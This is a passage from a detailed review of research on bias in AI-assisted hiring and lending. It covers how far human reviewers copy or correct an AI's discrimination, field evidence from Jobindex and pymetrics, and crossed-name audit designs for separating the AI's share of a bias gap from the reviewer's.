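In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany who make hiring or lending decisions for a living. About half worked in human resources and half in banking. The HR professionals chose whom to hire from 12 pairs of applicants, and the bankers chose whom to lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

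The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. Those in the hiring task had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The HR professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. Predicting arithmetic performance from details such as age and income differs considerably from reading résumés.

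One group of professionals had no AI. Another used a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality and favored men and Germans. A third used a "fair" AI that ignored both. Both AIs graded each applicant from double minus to double plus and showed how each characteristic they considered had affected the grade. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

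Participants chose the applicant with the better AI grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two steps apart. Ignoring the AI would give a rate of 50%, and always following it would give 100%. Participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed the AI far more often. The HR professionals would have made better hires by following the AI's recommendations. With the generic AI, the people they hired had solved an average of 59.9 sums, compared with 64.8 for the people it recommended.

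Professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one, and did not rate the fair AI as fairer. The warning about discrimination is therefore unlikely to explain why they ignored the advice, because participants with the fair AI received no such warning. A more likely explanation is that the applicants differed in ways the professionals could see and had opinions about. Just before the task, the researchers had asked the professionals which characteristics they preferred and shown them a table of their answers, which may have encouraged them to follow those preferences. The candidates in the American experiment had nearly equal qualifications, so participants had less to weigh against the AI's advice.

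The generic AI still led participants to choose Italian applicants less often. Two accounts of the experiment agree that it also shifted choices toward men, but they differ on how far. Without AI, participants favored women, choosing them over otherwise similar men about 54% of the time. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that the generic AI turned this preference into discrimination against women. According to the detailed results in the full report, it reduced the bias against men and reversed it only among male participants.

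Participants also added biases of their own. Germans preferred German applicants, and the fair AI, which ignored nationality, did not change that. Participants who had stated a stronger preference for women or Italians chose them more often, and this relationship was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. An auditor who tested only the fair AI would have found no difference by nationality and missed the one in participants' final decisions.

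Gaudeul and colleagues found no link between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they followed it. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues in interviews that they were confident they were in control, but given this finding, their confidence is weak evidence that they are.

### Noticing a bias and correcting it

*Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) tested, in a German experiment, whether people who notice that an AI is biased change its scores. The 260 participants, most of whom had no experience in human resources, rated applicants for jobs as an AI manager and a software developer. For each job, they saw eight men, each with a photo, name, age, qualifications and a score from 0% to 100%, and could change the score with a slider.

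Two of the eight applicants had Turkish names, and each had a German counterpart with equal qualifications. For half of the participants, the algorithm scored both applicants in a pair nearly the same. For the other half, it scored the Turkish applicant 10% lower and never included him among the two finalists. The researchers had fixed the finalists in advance, so changing the scores did not affect the outcome.

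Participants changed the scores more when the algorithm was biased, but the effect was small, with the bias explaining about 1.6% of the variation in how much they changed the scores. On average, they raised the Turkish applicants' scores and lowered the Germans', which suggests that they corrected part of the bias. But the main measure adds up changes in both directions, so it does not show how much of the 10% penalty remained.

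About 60% of the participants who saw the biased scores did not report the bias even when the researchers asked directly whether the algorithm had favored Germans. People who had changed more scores were more likely to notice it. The researchers think editing the scores made people look more closely, but people who spotted the bias early may instead have made more changes because of it.

Participants with more negative attitudes toward Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias. This fits the theory of selective adherence, which holds that people follow an algorithm more readily when it agrees with their stereotypes. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also describe an earlier experiment by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which people were more likely to follow negative advice about members of a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Their own results on this point are weaker, since only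 one of the six correlations they calculated between attitudes and the size of the corrections was significant.

If selective adherence is common, a single pass-through figure can mislead. A reviewer might copy an AI's bias against Turkish applicants but correct a bias against Germans, and averaging the two would hide the difference. The American experiment showed little sign of such a difference in high-status jobs, where pass-through for severe bias was 0.83 when the AI favored White candidates and 0.79 when it favored non-White candidates. Auditors should still test bias in both directions, because reviewers at a particular employer may respond differently.

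### Equally good models, different effects

Two models with similar accuracy can influence reviewers differently. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, using workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker read eight short professional biographies, four of people in one occupation, such as surgeon, and four of people in a similar one, such as physician. The worker had to pick the four people in the first occupation. The researchers removed the names, but pronouns still revealed gender, and each occupation had as many women as men.

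Workers chose alone or with yes-or-no advice from one of three models. One recommended people at random. Another was a neural network, and the third was a simpler model that gave each word in a biography a weight and added up the weights. The screen looked the same whichever model gave the advice. The researchers measured bias as the share of women with the right occupation who were correctly picked, minus the same share for men. A positive number means that the result favored women:

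| | Paralegals | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +9 points | −6 points |
| Random model | +3 | −4 |
| People with random model | +7 | −13 |
| Neural network | +11 | −7 |
| People with neural network | +3 | −3 |
| Word-weight model | +23 | −16 |
| People with word-weight model | +15 | −16 |

People who used the word-weight model favored female paralegals and male surgeons more than people who chose alone did, while people who used the neural network showed no significant bias in any of the six occupations. Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to how often people followed each model's wrong recommendations. People accepted 70% to 81% of them from the word-weight model and 50% to 66% from the neural network, which was close to the rate for random advice. The researchers suggest that people may have found the simpler word-weight model easier to understand, though neither model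 came with an explanation.

In the results for surgeons, people who received random advice favored men by 13 points, almost as much as those who used the word-weight model, although the random model had hardly any bias to pass on. Chance, or the mere presence of advice, may explain some of the effect that the researchers attribute to the word-weight model. They also describe the neural network as unbiased on its own, but their results show a significant bias in three of the six occupations, so people there were correcting biased advice rather than receiving neutral advice.

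Pass-through becomes unreliable when the AI's bias is small. If the random model serves as the neutral condition, pass-through for the word-weight model was 0.4 for paralegals, a plausible partial correction. For the neural network and surgeons, it was −3.3, because people's choices moved 10 points toward women while the AI's recommendations moved 3 points toward men. The size of that value mostly reflects division by a small number rather than a huge overcorrection. An auditor should calculate pass-through only when the AI's bias is much larger than the margin of error.

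The word-weight model also made people more accurate. They correctly identified 66% to 75% of the people in each occupation with it, 61% to 70% with the neural network, and 52% to 61% alone. An employer who chose the tool that most improved recruiters' accuracy would have picked the one that made them more biased.

A better AI can also make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), the economist Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to evaluate résumés with AI advice of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the résumés and judged applicants less accurately than those with the weaker one. The experiment did not measure discrimination, but recruiters who check the advice less would presumably miss more of its biases too. An audit of how much one model's bias affects reviewers' decisions may therefore underestimate the effect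 for a more capable successor.

### Advice in the form of a summary

None of these experiments showed people an AI-written summary of an applicant. Wilson and colleagues and Peng and colleagues used yes-or-no recommendations, the German experiment used scores, and the Joint Research Centre used grades. Seshadri and colleagues did show summaries to HR professionals, but not ones that differed because of the applicants' names.

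Research outside hiring shows that a summary can change a decision. Alessa and colleagues (2025) studied how language models change a text's framing when they summarize it, for example by making a mixed review sound positive. Participants were more likely to say they would buy a product after reading an AI summary of a review than after reading the review itself. Summaries could plausibly influence recruiters too, but a recruiter responsible for a hire has more reason than a shopper to check the original.

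Bias in a summary could pass through to decisions more or less than bias in a recommendation. A recruiter can disagree with a "no" after reading the résumé, but she cannot consider a qualification the summary left out unless she opens the résumé. However, small differences in wording, like those Nghiem and colleagues measured, may affect her decision less because she may not notice them. Experiments with recommendations cannot show which effect is larger.

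### When hiding group membership from the AI backfires

If a vendor hides applicants' names from the AI but a reviewer can still see them, the reviewer may treat applicants less equally than if the AI had considered group membership. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen.

The reviewer in the model wants to predict an applicant's performance accurately but starts with a mistaken belief about two groups. Suppose that among nursing assistants with similar résumés, group A scores 1 point higher than group B on average, but the reviewer believes the difference is 5 points. An AI that ignores group membership predicts that these applicants will average 70 points. The reviewer may revise her estimate of the overall average, but the prediction gives her no information about the difference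 between the groups, so she will predict about 72.5 for an applicant from group A and 67.5 for one from group B.

An AI that considers group membership instead gives her the average for the applicant's own group. She combines this with her earlier belief, and gives the AI more weight the more data it has. In the simplest version of the model, with n past workers divided equally between the groups, the average difference between her predictions is

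(σ² × δ + (n/2) × τ² × Δ) / (σ² + (n/2) × τ²).

Here δ is the difference she believed in, Δ is the true difference, σ² is how much individual workers vary, and τ² is how uncertain she was about each group's average. With 100 past workers, σ² = 100 and τ² = 4, her predictions differ by (100 × 5 + 200 × 1)/300, or about 2.3 points:

| | Difference in the AI's predictions | Difference in the reviewer's predictions |
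|---|---|---|
| AI ignores group membership | 0 | 5.0 |
| AI considers group membership | 1.0 | 2.3 |

The AI that ignores group membership looks better when the software is tested alone, but it leads to a larger gap in the reviewer's predictions. Gillis and colleagues prove more generally that if the reviewer overestimates the difference between groups and the AI has enough data, the gap in her predictions is smaller when the AI considers group membership. The exception is a reviewer so certain of her belief that no evidence can change it.

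In this example, hiding group membership leaves the reviewer's gap at 5 points, the same as without an AI, but she misses the information that would have reduced it. The example assumes that her bias comes from a mistaken belief. If she simply dislikes members of group B, accurate information about their performance won't help. If the past workers' scores come from prejudiced supervisors, she would learn their prejudice from the AI's group averages.

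Even where the model applies, considering race or sex in hiring could be disparate treatment under US law. The safer remedy is to hide the name from the reviewer too. She then cannot apply her belief about the groups unless the rest of the résumé reveals the applicant's group.

In one experiment, 1,241 online participants guessed how well other people had done on a math test. They saw each test-taker's gender, age and education, along with an average score for similar people. For some participants, the average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's gender. Participants who saw the combined average predicted that men would do better, although women had actually done better. This predicted gap disappeared among participants who saw the gender-specific average.

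This result depends on which people the researchers compared, although it seems to confirm the model. Women in the sample were less likely than men to have a college degree, and participants mistakenly took this as a sign that the women would do worse. When the researchers compared men and women of the same age and education, participants who saw the combined average rated them about equally. Those who saw gender-specific averages rated the women higher, and the women had in fact done better. A matched-pair audit also compares men and women with similar backgrounds, so it would have found that hiding gender from the algorithm made the predictions more equal. It would have missed the gap across all the test-takers that the gender-specific averages removed.

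## What happens when recruiters use AI in real hiring

In the experiments with biased advice, researchers controlled the AI's bias. They lose most of that control when they study real hiring, because recruiters decide when to use the software and applicants differ in ways researchers cannot fully measure. Studies of real hiring also rarely record both the AI's recommendation and the decision a recruiter made after seeing it. Some record what the AI recommended but not what recruiters then did, and others have the AI and the recruiters judge the same applicants separately.

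### A list that recruiters could skip

Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI ranker has shown them a list of 100 recommended candidates before they search, and they can use the list or skip it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters used the AI's list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. They contacted an average of 23 people per vacancy.

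The researchers, one of whom works at Jobindex, compared women's chances of selection with men's using a measure called the conditional demographic parity ratio:

ratio = P(selected | woman) / P(selected | man).

If recruiters contact 8 of every 1,000 women in the database and 10 of every 1,000 men, the ratio is 0.8. This ratio always divides the women's rate by the men's, so unlike an impact ratio, it can exceed 1. Jobindex stopped asking for people's gender in 2021, and the researchers inferred it from first names where it was missing. The trends were the same when they used only the CVs with a self-reported gender.

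| Candidates | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top picks, as many as the recruiter contacted | 0.699 |
| People contacted when recruiters skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| People contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| People found in later searches, after using the list | 0.876 |
| Everyone contacted when recruiters used the list | 0.854 |

At face value, the AI alone would have put women at the greatest disadvantage, and recruiters who used its list came closest to equality. Kaya and Bogers conclude that human and AI recruiting work better together than separately. They suggest that going through the AI's list influenced the recruiters' later searches, and that closer attention to candidates leads to fairer choices. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.734 for candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.783 for those they clicked on and 0.854 for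 those they contacted.

### Why this does not show that review removes bias

Recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed. The mix of vacancies can change the ratio even if nobody treats men and women differently. Suppose the database has as many women as men, but 80% of the electricians are men and 80% of the nurses are women. Recruiters ignore gender and contact 20 people for each of 100 vacancies. If 60 of the vacancies are for electricians and 40 for nurses, they contact 1,120 men and 880 women, a ratio of 0.79. If 55 are for electricians and 45 for nurses, they contact 1,060 men and 940 women, and the ratio rises to 0.89.

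The Jobindex figures suggest that the vacancies where recruiters used the AI's list already differed from those where they skipped it. The AI made a list for every vacancy, so its lists should have been equally balanced in both groups if the vacancies were alike. But the ratio for the full lists was 0.659 where recruiters used them and 0.642 overall, which implies about 0.61 where recruiters skipped them. The same calculation for the AI's top picks gives 0.71 where recruiters used the list and about 0.68 where they skipped it. These gaps of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 existed before recruiters had done anything. Recruiters who used the list did better than those who skipped it by only 0.041 (0.854 compared with 0.813), so the choice of vacancies could explain most or all of the improvement. (The paper's text gives 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813.)

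One comparison avoids this problem because it covers only vacancies where recruiters used the list. The AI's top picks had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters contacted from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Recruiters therefore chose women and men more evenly than the AI had. But Jobindex hid names, photos, dates of birth and gender in the search results, so recruiters probably were not correcting a gender bias they had noticed. They may have given some kinds of experience more weight than the AI did, and women on the list may have had more of that experience. If recruiters had seen names, they might also have added a bias of their own.

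The ratio does not hold qualifications fixed either. Conditional parity is supposed to compare equally qualified people, but the main results compare everyone with a CV online. The researchers also calculated the ratio within 87 job categories, and recruiters contacted men at a higher rate than women in 74 of them. The ratio was 0.59 for electricians and 2.43 for medical secretaries. In childcare it was 0.73, although women had 64% of the CVs. These figures make it less likely that the mix of jobs explains the whole gap. But men and women in the same category may still differ in experience or in where they live. The researchers also did not report the categories separately for recruiters who used the AI and those who did not.

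The outcome is also an early one. Jobindex knows whom its recruiters contacted and who replied, but not who got the job.

### One vendor's scores at 156 employers

Pooling data from thousands of vacancies can also hide a gap between groups. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a vendor whose software scores applicants on how they play short online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent between December 2018 and December 2022, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used these scores.

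The games measure traits such as risk-taking, altruism and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Applicants whom the model scored above 0.5 were marked "recommend". On average, these were 58% of the applicants for a position.

The researchers counted a position as having an adverse impact on a racial group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8, a threshold US regulators use as a warning sign, and the difference was statistically significant. They made the significance test stricter because they were testing hundreds of positions. They could include only the 40% of applicants who had reported their race, and only positions with at least 30 such applicants.

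With all positions pooled, no group fell below the threshold. The models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the impact ratios were 0.91 and 0.90. The results for individual positions looked worse:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Applicants who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
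| Share of the group's applications sent to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if rates there had been equal | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford's own account, *AI hiring tools show racial bias*, describes the 26% and 15% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications. Neither percentage measures how many people lost a recommendation because of the gap. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact, and about 29% more of these applications would have been recommended if the rates had been equal.

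Luck could explain part of the gap for Black applicants, but not most of it. Comparing each group with whichever group did best exaggerates differences, because the best result is usually partly luck. But by the same method, White applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions and Hispanic applicants in 0.8%.

A matched-pair audit that varied names would have missed this gap. The models scored only gameplay, so two applicants who played identically would get the same score whatever their names. The gap is a possible disparate impact, and it appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove such gaps from its models before using them. The researchers had no data on job performance, so they could not tell whether the games measured something the jobs required.

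### Rejected by every model

Because pymetrics gave each applicant an identification number, Bommasani and colleagues could also follow people from one employer to the next. They found that 10% of those who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten.

If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants (the average) and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them (0.418⁴), as would about 0.02% of those who applied to ten. The observed rates were higher than these, and significantly higher than the researchers' more careful baseline, which used the rejection rates of the positions people had actually applied to.

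Some of this repetition comes from how the system works. The vendor reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, so a second employer often received a score based on the same gameplay. Also, 42 of the models served more than one employer, so an applicant rejected by one of these models at one company would get the same score at another that used it.

The researchers had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and obtained usable results for 939 applicants. Every one of them was recommended by at least 52 models. But people do not apply everywhere. When simulated applicants applied only to positions connected to their real choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

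Bommasani and colleagues attribute the extra rejections to employers' reliance on one vendor, pymetrics. They support this by showing that in Kline and colleagues' audit of large US firms, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was about what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive, so there were no weak applicants for every employer to reject. Real applicants differ in quality, so recruiters who did not use pymetrics might also agree on whom to reject. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality.

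The records end with the AI's recommendation, so they don't show what employers decided. Because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, the researchers think employers very probably rejected anyone the AI did not recommend. Recruiters with fewer applications to read may look further down the list. In earlier work that the researchers cite, which involved fewer applications, applicants in the bottom half of an AI ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

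### When evaluators see the AI's score

Researchers can measure how an AI score changes reviewers' decisions by showing it to some reviewers and not to others. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, did this in one of two field experiments on recruitment for technology jobs. Reviewers who did not see the scores assessed women less favorably than men, and showing the scores closed this gap.

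The vendor Sapia.ai gives more detail in *How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*. In the study, 500 technology workers evaluated applicants. Some saw only each applicant's gender, some did not see it, and some saw both the gender and the AI score. The first group chose significantly more men, while the other two chose equal numbers of men and women.

An AI score can therefore reduce a reviewer's bias when the score does not favor the group the reviewer prefers. But hiding the applicant's gender worked just as well and needs no AI. The comparison does not show how these evaluators would have responded to a score that favored men. Avery and colleagues argue that the tool would have to be substantially biased against women before it produced less diversity than hiring without AI. That conclusion draws on both of their experiments, including the effect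 of AI on who applies.

At least one study points the other way. *After the algorithms* (Bursell and Roumbanis, 2024) examines how managers at a large company with many sites choose among applicants after an algorithm has assessed them. Bommasani and colleagues cite it as finding that people's judgments after algorithmic recommendations were more discriminatory than human judgments alone. This may be because the algorithm sends managers applicants who are similar on its criteria, leaving them to choose by personal preference.

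Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, used almost the design an auditor would want. They randomly assigned 1,108 applicants for software and data jobs, all of whom had completed an AI interview, to recruiters who saw the AI's report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a résumé score. But they measured whether shortlisted applicants passed a final interview with a manager, and reported no comparison of shortlisting rates by sex or race. Such a comparison would have been imprecise anyway. Each group had about 70 finalists, from a pool that was about one-fifth women, so the share of women could have differed by up to about 13 points by chance.

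### The same interviews, judged twice

In a later experiment, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored 1,019 interviews with applicants for technology jobs in the US. The AI scored women and underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic applicants, higher than the recruiters did. Shortlists based on its scores included over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more minority applicants.

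These were real applicants whose answers differed, so the comparison shows that the AI and the recruiters disagreed about the groups, but not which was right. The researchers then checked the applicants' careers a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a job and at what level, which suggests that the recruiters had underrated some of the women and minority applicants. Performance at work would be stronger evidence. Most of the largest US companies use the same AI tool, so applicants it scores highly may have found jobs partly because other employers relied on it too.

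The recruiters in this experiment did not work from the AI's scores. An employer who gave recruiters the scores might get shortlists like the AI's, like the recruiters' own, or somewhere in between.

### Applicants who leave before anyone judges them

AI can also change who stays in the process. In the 2026 experiment by Avery and colleagues, some applicants had to record answers to interview questions on a website, with no interviewer present. This requirement reduced the share who continued by 45 percentage points, while a live online interview reduced it by 17 points. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. In a second experiment by Aka and colleagues, three-quarters of the 25,536 people invited to a 30- to 40-minute AI interview did not complete it. The dropout rate was about 1.3 to 1.5 points higher for women than for comparable men.

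Avery and colleagues (2024) found the opposite effect. When applicants knew that AI would assess them, the gap between men's and women's application completion rates narrowed, and a survey suggested that women expected less bias from AI than from people. The demands of the process may matter as much as who does the judging, since recording oneself is a different burden from submitting an application.

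Matched-pair audits miss these effects because fictitious applicants never give up on an application. An employer can detect the effects by comparing who starts an application with who completes it.

Applicants who complete an AI interview may feel more fairly treated. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. In a survey, 3.30% of those assigned to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those assigned to a human. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* presents this as a sign that the AI interviewers avoided some biases. That may be right, but applicants might also notice less discrimination from software because they expect it to be neutral. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and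 the survey does not show whether men and women with similar interviews were equally likely to get an offer.

### Why recruiters at Jobindex did not copy the AI

In the online experiment by Wilson and colleagues, people copied most of the AI's bias. At Jobindex, the people recruiters contacted were more evenly divided between men and women than the AI's top picks. Both results can be right, because the Jobindex recruiters had far more freedom. They had 100 recommendations to choose from and could search a database for more candidates. Participants in the experiment chose among nearly equal candidates, so they gave up little by following the AI.

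Recruiters seem to have used the database heavily. The ratio for everyone contacted, 0.854, is much closer to the 0.876 for people found in later searches than to the 0.791 for people from the AI's list. If it is roughly a weighted average of the two, only about a quarter of the people contacted came from the list, even when recruiters used it.

Pass-through cannot be calculated for Jobindex without comparing whom recruiters contacted with whom they would have contacted from an unbiased list. None of these field studies reports that comparison. The pymetrics records have a different limitation. An employer with thousands of applications may never open the ones the AI did not recommend, in which case almost all of the AI's bias would pass into the rejections even though no recruiter had been persuaded by its advice.

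The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment kept favoring their own nationality even when a fair AI advised them, but the evaluators in the 2024 experiment by Avery and colleagues stopped favoring men once they saw an AI's scores. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show why their results differed. Reviewers probably depend most on an AI when it determines which applications they read or when the applicants seem similar, and least when they have the time and means to find other candidates. An employer could test this by giving randomly chosen recruiters a list from a less biased ranker and comparing whom they contact with whom the other recruiters contact.

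## How to audit the AI and the human reviewer together

An ordinary matched-pair audit measures the total gap, the difference in callbacks between matched applicants when the AI and the reviewer see the same name. Suppose an employer calls back 30 of every 100 White-named applicants for nursing assistant jobs and 23 of every 100 Black-named ones. Bias in either the summarizer or the reviewer alone could produce this 7-point gap. Sending more applications would shrink the margin of error but wouldn't show where the gap comes from, because the AI and the reviewer would still see the same name on each application.

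### Four combinations of names

An auditor can separate the two explanations by giving the AI one name and the reviewer another. Y(a, h) is the callback rate when the AI sees name a and the reviewer sees name h, where each name is either White (W) or Black (B). An ordinary audit measures only Y(W, W) and Y(B, B). A crossed design also measures Y(B, W) and Y(W, B).

The auditor has the AI summarize or score an application under a White name, then shows that output to some reviewers with a White name attached and to others with a Black name. The auditor does the same with the output the AI produces under a Black name. Each reviewer sees only one version of an application, and the original résumé, which they can open, has the same name as the rest of their screen.

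Suppose the audit finds these callback rates, in percent:

| | Reviewer sees White name | Reviewer sees Black name |
|---|---|---|
| AI sees White name | 30 | 29 |
| AI sees Black name | 26 | 23 |

The total gap is still 30 − 23 = 7 points. The AI-route gap, which comes from changing only the name the AI sees, is 4 points if the reviewer sees a White name (30 − 26) and 6 points if the reviewer sees a Black name (29 − 23). The reviewer-route gap, which comes from changing only the name the reviewer sees, is 1 point if the AI sees a White name (30 − 29) and 3 points if the AI sees a Black name (26 − 23).

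An applicant starting from 30 loses 4 points for having a Black name if only the AI sees the name, 1 point if only the reviewer sees it, and 7 points if both do. The separate effects add up to 5 points, so the other 2 come from the AI and the reviewer together. Perhaps reviewers are more willing to overlook a lukewarm summary when the applicant has a White name.

The AI accounts for either 6 or 4 of the 7 points, depending on whether reviewers behave as they do now or treat all applicants alike. If the vendor made the AI treat everyone as it now treats White-named applicants and reviewers did not change, the gap would fall from 7 points to 1, a reduction of 6. If reviewers instead treated everyone as they now treat White-named applicants and the AI did not change, the gap would fall to 4, all of it due to the AI. An auditor who needs a single figure for each route can average its two values,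 which gives 5 points for the AI and 2 for the reviewer, but should publish all four rates.

The routes can also cancel out:

| | Reviewer sees White name | Reviewer sees Black name |
|---|---|---|
| AI sees White name | 25 | 22 |
| AI sees Black name | 28 | 25 |

The total gap is zero, so an ordinary audit would find nothing. But the AI-route gap is −3 points, which means the AI favors Black names, and the reviewer-route gap is +3 points. This combination is plausible because several recent models slightly favored Black names in tests, while large US employers favored White ones. If the vendor removed the AI's preference, Black-named applicants would end up 3 points behind.

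### Direct and systemic discrimination

The economics paper *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) uses a closely related framework. It defines direct discrimination as treating people differently because of their group when everything else in their files is the same. Systemic discrimination arises when direct discrimination in other decisions has already made the files differ. Total discrimination includes both. If the reviewer makes the decision and the AI's output is part of the file, direct, systemic and total discrimination correspond to the reviewer-route gap, the AI-route gap and the total gap, respectively.

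They illustrate the difference with an invented example. A nurse writes down each patient's history, and a doctor reads the notes before deciding whether to recommend cancer screening. One economist gives the doctor identical notes for Black and White patients and finds that White patients get slightly fewer recommendations. Another has Black and White patients tell the nurse identical histories and finds that White patients get slightly more. Both findings are correct, because the nurse describes White patients' histories in more serious language and the doctor corrects for only part of this. Similarly, an auditor who tested recruiters with identical AI summaries could find bias against the group that the whole process favors.

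Researchers who use this framework must choose which earlier decisions to include. A crossed audit starts with the application, so it leaves out any discrimination at school or in earlier jobs that made real applicants' résumés differ.

Bohren and colleagues also ran the experiment that comes closest to a crossed audit with human reviewers. They gave a language model identical résumés under men's and women's names and had it write recommendation letters for jobs in science and technology. Then 296 hiring managers each evaluated four fictitious candidates. They rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to recommend each one for the next stage, and estimated an hourly wage. The applications came in three versions:

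- a man's name with a letter written for a man
- a woman's name with a letter written for a man, after the researchers had changed the name and pronouns
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman

Women with letters written for women scored 0.286 standard deviations lower on hiring likelihood than men with letters written for men. Changing only the letter produced a gap of 0.266, and changing only the name made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that the language of the letters caused essentially all of the discrimination.

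That conclusion holds for women's names, but the researchers did not test men's names with letters written for women. In the example with the 7-point gap, an auditor who left out the corresponding combination would see rates of 30, 29 and 23 and attribute 6 of the 7 points to the AI. With the missing rate of 26, the auditor would see that the same change in the AI's output lowers the rate for White-named applicants by only 4 points.

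Reviewers' reactions to the letters were also hard to predict from the text alone. The researchers scored the letters for language about ability, leadership, independence and being a standout. Earlier studies had found that such language differed between men's and women's letters. These scores explained little of the managers' ratings, and adjusting for them barely reduced the gap. An auditor who measures only the wording of AI summaries could therefore miss the differences that affect reviewers.

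Warning reviewers about bias in an earlier stage may not help much. An earlier version of the paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas's *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), reports an experiment with the same structure in which Black-named applicants were given weaker work experience to reflect earlier discrimination. The hiring managers knew the reason for this difference but still rated these applicants about 0.2 standard deviations lower than the White-named ones. In a laboratory experiment in the same version, people who predicted workers' performance from a biased signal corrected part of the bias when they knew about it. Others saw only these predictions, much as a hiring manager receives a recruiter's shortlist, and made no significant correction even though they also knew about the original bias.

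No published study seems to have tested all four combinations with human reviewers. Zollo and colleagues used a language model to simulate the manager. Wilson and colleagues used human reviewers but set the AI's recommendations themselves, so no AI was responding to a name. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) studied both recommendation and recruitment experimentally, but people made the recommendations. It is therefore unknown how often the AI and the reviewer compound or cancel each other's bias in hiring.

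### Why fair parts need not make a fair whole

Testing the AI and the reviewers separately is not enough to conclude that the whole process is fair or that it is unfair. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that decisions that are each fair in isolation can combine into an unfair system, and that seemingly unfair parts can combine into a fair one.

Their main standard of fairness requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. Matched applicants are identical for the job's purposes, so their chances should be equal. If the AI is equally likely to produce any given output under either name, and the reviewer responds to each output the same way under either name, the total gap must be zero. Under a standard this strict, combining a fair AI with a fair reviewer does produce a fair process, at least when applicants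 do not compete.

Most audits use a weaker standard and check whether groups get equal results on average. Suppose a vendor reports that a ranker's scores average 70 under both White and Black names. Every application scores 70 under a White name, but under a Black name half score 60 and half score 80. A reviewer who ignores names and interviews everyone with at least 75 points would interview half of the Black-named applicants and none of the White-named ones. A lower cutoff, such as 65, would reverse the gap, as in Heckman and Siegelman's objection about unequal spread.

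Dwork and Ilvento give a similar example about two groups with different mixes of qualifications. Everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of acceptance. In the second, half of the people have a 50% chance and half are certain to be accepted, so the average is also 75%. If everyone applies to two places and needs only one acceptance, the success rate is 93.75% for the first group and 87.5% for the second. In hiring, an applicant may instead have to pass both the AI and the reviewer. If both stages had these acceptance rates and decided independently, the second group would have the higher success rate, at 62.5% compared with 56.25% for the first.

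Small differences at each stage can also add up. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) models hiring as two choices, whom to interview and then whom to hire, and shows that the whole process may not meet a standard of equal opportunity even if each choice does. For example, if the impact ratio is 0.85 at the AI stage and 0.85 among the applicants who reach the reviewer, both stages are above regulators' threshold of 0.8, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72.

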